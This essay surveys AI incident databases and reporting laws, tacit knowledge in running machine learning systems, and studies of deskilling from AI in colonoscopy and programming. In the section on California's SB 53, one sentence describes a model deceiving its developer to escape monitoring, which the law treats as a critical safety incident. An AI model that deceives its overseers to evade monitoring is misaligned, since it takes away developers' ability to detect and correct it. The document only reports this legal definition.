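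Two public collections cover AI incidents specifically. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, has more than a thousand incidents. People submit and edit the reports, which come mostly from the press. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. The software covers far more articles than volunteers could read, but it is also more likely to misclassify them.

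Both collections depend on what journalists choose to write about, and journalists are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults a customer than a grocery forecast that slowly gets worse. Counts from these sources are therefore a poor guide to trends. Suppose there are 50,000 incidents every year, and the press covers 1% of them one year and 2% the next. The database would record 500 and then 1,000, even though the number of incidents stayed the same. The collections are better for finding precedents, since one good example is enough. A hospital that is about to buy an alarm, for instance, can look up how similar alarms have failed elsewhere.

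### What the law makes companies report

Mandatory reports could correct some of this bias, because companies would have to disclose incidents that no journalist had heard of. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. A deleted booking system or a month of worse answers would not be serious enough to qualify.

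New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours to report an incident. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act is broader in one respect, because it covers "high-risk" uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, whoever made the model. Providers must report serious incidents to national authorities within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and widespread harm. This duty was to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on.

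These laws inform governments much more than they inform other engineers. California exempts the reports from public records requests, and its Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first annual summary until 2027. A company could therefore have reported an incident in 2026 without the public knowing. The summary will contain anonymised, aggregated information, which may show how many incidents companies reported but is unlikely to explain how engineers diagnosed them.

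## Why part of the experience stays unwritten

Even a long and honest postmortem leaves out some of what the responders knew. This knowledge goes unwritten for different reasons, which need different remedies, though people often call all of it tacit knowledge.

| Why it stays unwritten | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has taken the trouble | A jump in requests at Anthropic often means a lost cache | Time to write, and somewhere to put it |
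| It is too local or short-lived | Which noisy alert to ignore this week | Cheaper notes, or a colleague to ask |
| The person can't fully state it | Why a graph looks wrong | Working beside that person, or many examples |

Leaving short-lived knowledge unwritten can be rational. A note that takes 30 minutes to write and saves someone ten minutes a week will have saved only 20 minutes if the system changes after two weeks. If it stays true for a year, it saves more than eight hours. Notes take much less effort when an AI agent writes its own lessons file, but someone still has to remove the ones that are no longer true.

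The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the case for knowledge that people can't fully state. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and gave the example of recognising a face. Cycling is another. A cyclist who leans at an angle *θ* while riding at speed *v* must follow a curve of radius

*r* = *v*² / (*g* × tan *θ*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. Most cyclists have never seen the formula, and a beginner who memorises it will still fall off. So a physicist can state the rule, but the statement doesn't give anyone the skill.

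The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge further in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge is what people could explain but haven't, perhaps because they keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like knowing how cyclists and drivers give way to each other in a particular city. Language models have learned many social conventions from text, so the claim in You On AI Field Guide's *Collective Tacit Knowledge* that no system can acquire this last kind from a community's texts alone now looks too strong in general. It is more plausible for the habits of a single team, such as whose complaints it treats as urgent, which may never appear in any text.

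### Lasers, sapphire and programs

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to copy a newly designed gas laser. Collins later reported that no scientist had succeeded using only written sources. Everyone who built a working laser had learned something crucial through personal contact, and talking to a go-between who hadn't built one was not enough.

In a later case, Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly a crystal stops ringing after a knock. Western laboratories did not repeat the measurement until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the delay to unstated knowledge of how to make the measurement.

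Neither case proves that the knowledge was impossible to write down. Scientific papers are short, and longer instructions might have worked. Personal contact also gives people a reason to persist. One physicist said of another difficult laser, "Once you know it will go you can do it." A visitor who has seen a device working may keep trying for an extra month, even without learning any new technique.

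The computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar argument about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He held that the main product of programming is the programmers' "theory" of the program, meaning their understanding of how it handles the problem it was written to solve, and that the code and documents are secondary. In one of his examples, the users of a large program had full documentation and guidance but regularly ran into trouble. The producer's own programmers, who had worked closely with the program for a long time, could easily clear up these problems.

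In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and giving useful results, and its death "becomes visible" only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The models O'Reilly describes, which companies relied on after the interns who made them had left, were dead in this sense. In Cloudflare's system, the column query that depended on permissions nobody remembered was perhaps dead too.

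Naur's example doesn't fully support the conclusion. The users' difficulties came from misunderstanding existing documents, so better readers might have avoided them. An AI model that can read every file in a repository is in some ways a much better reader. Opus 4.7 found Claude Code's reasoning bug when it had all the relevant code, but it can't read a reason that nobody recorded.

### What practitioners told interviewers

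The best-known interviews with people who run machine learning systems took place before ChatGPT, so they describe an earlier period. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers from different organisations in 2021 and 2022, for 45 to 75 minutes each. The engineers worked on products such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial models. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) is a later version of the same study, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

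Some of what these engineers described was undocumented. People fixed a pipeline in a hurry and didn't record the change, which created what Shankar and colleagues call "tribal knowledge". Teams also set limits on their data by hand, such as the highest plausible value for a feature, and the people who knew the right limits eventually left the company.

Other knowledge was about which alerts to ignore. One engineer said that about 90% of them needed no immediate action. On another team, new members found their first turn on call so alarming that the team assigned two people to every shift, one of whom followed along and asked questions. Pairing people was a sensible way to pass on knowledge that changes too quickly for a manual, and it may also have taught things the experienced engineer wouldn't have thought to write down.

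*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, held between May and July 2020. The practitioners worked on high-stakes uses such as cancer detection, landslide detection and suicide prevention. Of them, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a fault in the data causes problems that grow at later stages, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. For example, models trained on clean images of eyes failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them.

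These percentages describe the people interviewed, whom the researchers found partly through personal contacts, so they aren't a reliable estimate for the whole field. Sambasivan and colleagues also found that data work had little prestige compared with building models. A clinic worker could easily have written "the lens gets dusty", but if data work isn't rewarded, nobody might ask for that information. This is a problem of incentives, and calling it tacit knowledge makes it sound harder to solve than it is.

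Newer interviews also predate much of the current use of AI agents. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) draws on interviews from December 2024 to March 2025, in which 13 practitioners discussed turning prototypes into working products.

### When a hunch deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein studied how fire commanders make decisions under pressure. They usually recognised the fire as a familiar type, thought of one suitable action, imagined how it would play out, and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. They seldom compared options. The online notes *Expertise* list chess and firefighting as fields with considerable evidence for this kind of pattern recognition.

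Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, was better known for showing how badly confident experts can go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), he and Klein worked out when each of them was right. Intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to be predictable and the person has had a good chance to learn its regularities, which takes practice with prompt, clear feedback. The person's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

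In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before a blood test came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and drew up a list of signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. So when an expert says "I just knew", a better interviewer may still find out how. Etsy's facilitators had the same aim when they asked what exactly had seemed a little off.

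Work on machine learning systems meets the two conditions unevenly.

| What the engineer is judging | Are the patterns stable? | When does the answer come? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether undoing a release will stop the crashes | Mostly | Within minutes |
| Whether shoppers like a recommendation | Mostly, over short periods | Almost at once, from clicks |
| Whether a financial model is still accurate | Less so, because markets change | After two weeks or more, sometimes never |
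| Whether a sepsis alert was false | Until the patients or treatments change | After days |
| Whether a chatbot's new tone will harm people | Poorly known | After weeks or months, if at all |

The rows on recommendations and finance reflect what engineers told Shankar and colleagues. An engineer who worked on recommendations got "pretty immediate feedback", while one in finance said feedback was always at least two weeks late.

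Engineers also get less practice than it seems with failures that produce bad output without an error. An engineer who is on call one week in six and handles five incidents each time sees about 43 a year. If 14.5% of them are failures of this kind, as in Microsoft's older record of severe incidents, the engineer sees about six a year. That is too few to build much intuition, especially when the causes may take weeks to find. OpenAI's testers had even fewer major GPT-4o updates to learn from.

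Quick feedback can also mislead, since a repair can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. On-call work therefore probably trains good intuitions about how to stop the harm but much less reliable ones about its cause. I expect an experienced engineer's hunch that "this release is the problem" to be worth acting on at once, because undoing a release is easy and soon shows whether the hunch helped, but a hunch about why a model's answers have become duller needs to be tested.

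### Photocopier tips

Xerox's repair technicians are the classic example of workers who shared knowledge through conversation. The anthropologist Julian Orr, quoted in Works in Progress, found that they diagnosed a copier by piecing together a coherent story from scattered facts about the machine and its users. They kept up with how the machines behaved in the field mainly by telling each other these stories.

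Xerox's researchers first built an expert system, a program that diagnosed faults using written rules. Whalen and Bobrow (2011) recall in *Communal knowledge sharing* that it was the wrong tool because it covered known problems, while the technicians needed help with problems that weren't in the manual. Technicians often invented solutions to these, but few colleagues heard about them. According to destinationCRM's *Xerox's Field Techs Share Tips Globally*, a story might reach 10 or 15 of the 24,000 technicians.

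The project became Eureka, a database in which technicians recorded their own tips. According to KMWorld's *Eureka! Xerox discovers way to grow community knowledge*, each entry gave the author's name, the context of the problem and the solution. Technicians around the world contributed, so a lot of this supposedly tacit knowledge could be written down. The obstacle had been partly the way Xerox measured performance. Technicians in France said they were unwilling to share tips because the company compared their district with others.

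Duplicate tips piled up in Eureka and made the right one harder to find. Cox also objects, in *Reproducing Knowledge*, that later accounts turned the improvised, social knowledge Orr described into something a company could store and count, which suited Xerox's wish to rebrand itself and sell a product. The objection is fair, but there is still evidence that the tips were useful to write down. A technician can learn from a tip which part to replace, but is less likely to learn how to build a diagnosis from a customer's confused account, which is what Orr found so skilful.

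### Automating what nobody can state

Software now recognises faces, which was Polanyi's example of something people can do but can't explain. Developers trained models on many labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and the models learned patterns that the developers couldn't have listed. A machine may therefore be able to learn a skill even when people can't write it down as rules.

The same approach can work in operations. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues about an internal tool that used a model to reduce noisy alerts, based on which ones people had acted on and which they had ignored. Nobody had to explain what makes an alert worth reading. But such a tool also copies mistakes. If tired engineers ignore a real warning often enough, the tool may learn to hide it.

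Learning from examples also requires enough of them. There are millions of labelled faces, but a slow DNS Enactor overwrote a new plan at AWS only once. When a failure is that rare, a written account may be all that a person or a model has to learn from.

Today's agents make good use of such accounts but don't always add to them. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tested agents that trained other language models. The researchers condensed 908 documents, about 937,000 words, into short files on known pitfalls, silent failures and similar subjects. The agents consulted these files 18 times per run on one set of mathematics problems and 60 times on a harder one. They also had a file explaining how to record new lessons, but recorded none in any run. Anthropic's on-call setup has Claude add an entry after every incident, so whether agents record lessons may depend more on what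 the harness requires than on what models can do.

### Bainbridge's irony

If AI systems take over more of the diagnosis, engineers will get less practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave people to watch the system and take over when something abnormal happens. The operators then practise less, but the cases that reach them need the most skill. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that their successors wouldn't have that experience.

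The engineer in the earlier example handled about 43 incidents a year. If an AI agent resolved nine in ten, about four would remain, probably the hardest ones. Software engineers already report that their work is shifting towards supervision. For *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed engineers twice, six months apart, and 95 people answered both times. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing, evaluating and correcting what AI produces.

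The irony would matter less if AI systems also became good at the hard cases, and their scores on incident tests are rising quickly. But an agent can be unavailable during the outage it is supposed to diagnose, so Anthropic's engineers may most need their own skills when Claude is down.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The most discussed evidence that experienced people lose skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without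 it in the three months after.

The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

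*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The patients differed, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures didn't fall significantly. The first of these, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the main measure. It varies more between patients and so needs a larger sample, which makes the lack of significance weak evidence against a loss of skill. The second measure is a better objection, because the number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed at about 0.06 per examination.

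A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
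|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. For the less experienced doctors, adjusting for differences between patients removed nearly all the apparent gain that remained after AI. The result for that group is also uncertain because three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

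The two studies may both be right, since they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reassure a hospital that gives up the software more than one that keeps it and has it fail unexpectedly. If the Polish result holds up, it also suggests that regular days without AI aren't enough to protect a skill.

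Training with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

### Programmers who learned with a chatbot

For programmers, the better evidence is about skills that never form. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 developers into two groups and gave them up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. One group had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

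Developers who used AI averaged 50% and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to on-call work. Developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

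How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI group into six patterns:

| Pattern | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 39% |
| Relied on AI more and more | 4 | 35% |
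| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, about the same as the developers without AI. The 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. People chose their own approach, and the stronger programmers may have chosen differently, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects learning. The quiz also came right after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later. Users need to ask current agents far fewer questions than they asked a GPT-4o chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect that to increase the loss of learning.

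Other studies suggest the same, with similar uncertainty. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site. Users whose practice style suggested AI use tended to improve more slowly, except those on the rosters of elite competitions that forbid AI. Those competitors may use AI to support their practice instead of replacing it, or the competitions may select people who do.

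None of these studies tested engineers on real outages, and a company's usual records wouldn't reveal a loss of skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on AI use covers huge numbers of people but shows how they perform with the tools they have, not what they are learning. A team that resolves incidents faster every quarter could be getting worse at resolving them without AI. The team could check for this by running one of Google's Wheel of Misfortune exercises with the AI switched off.
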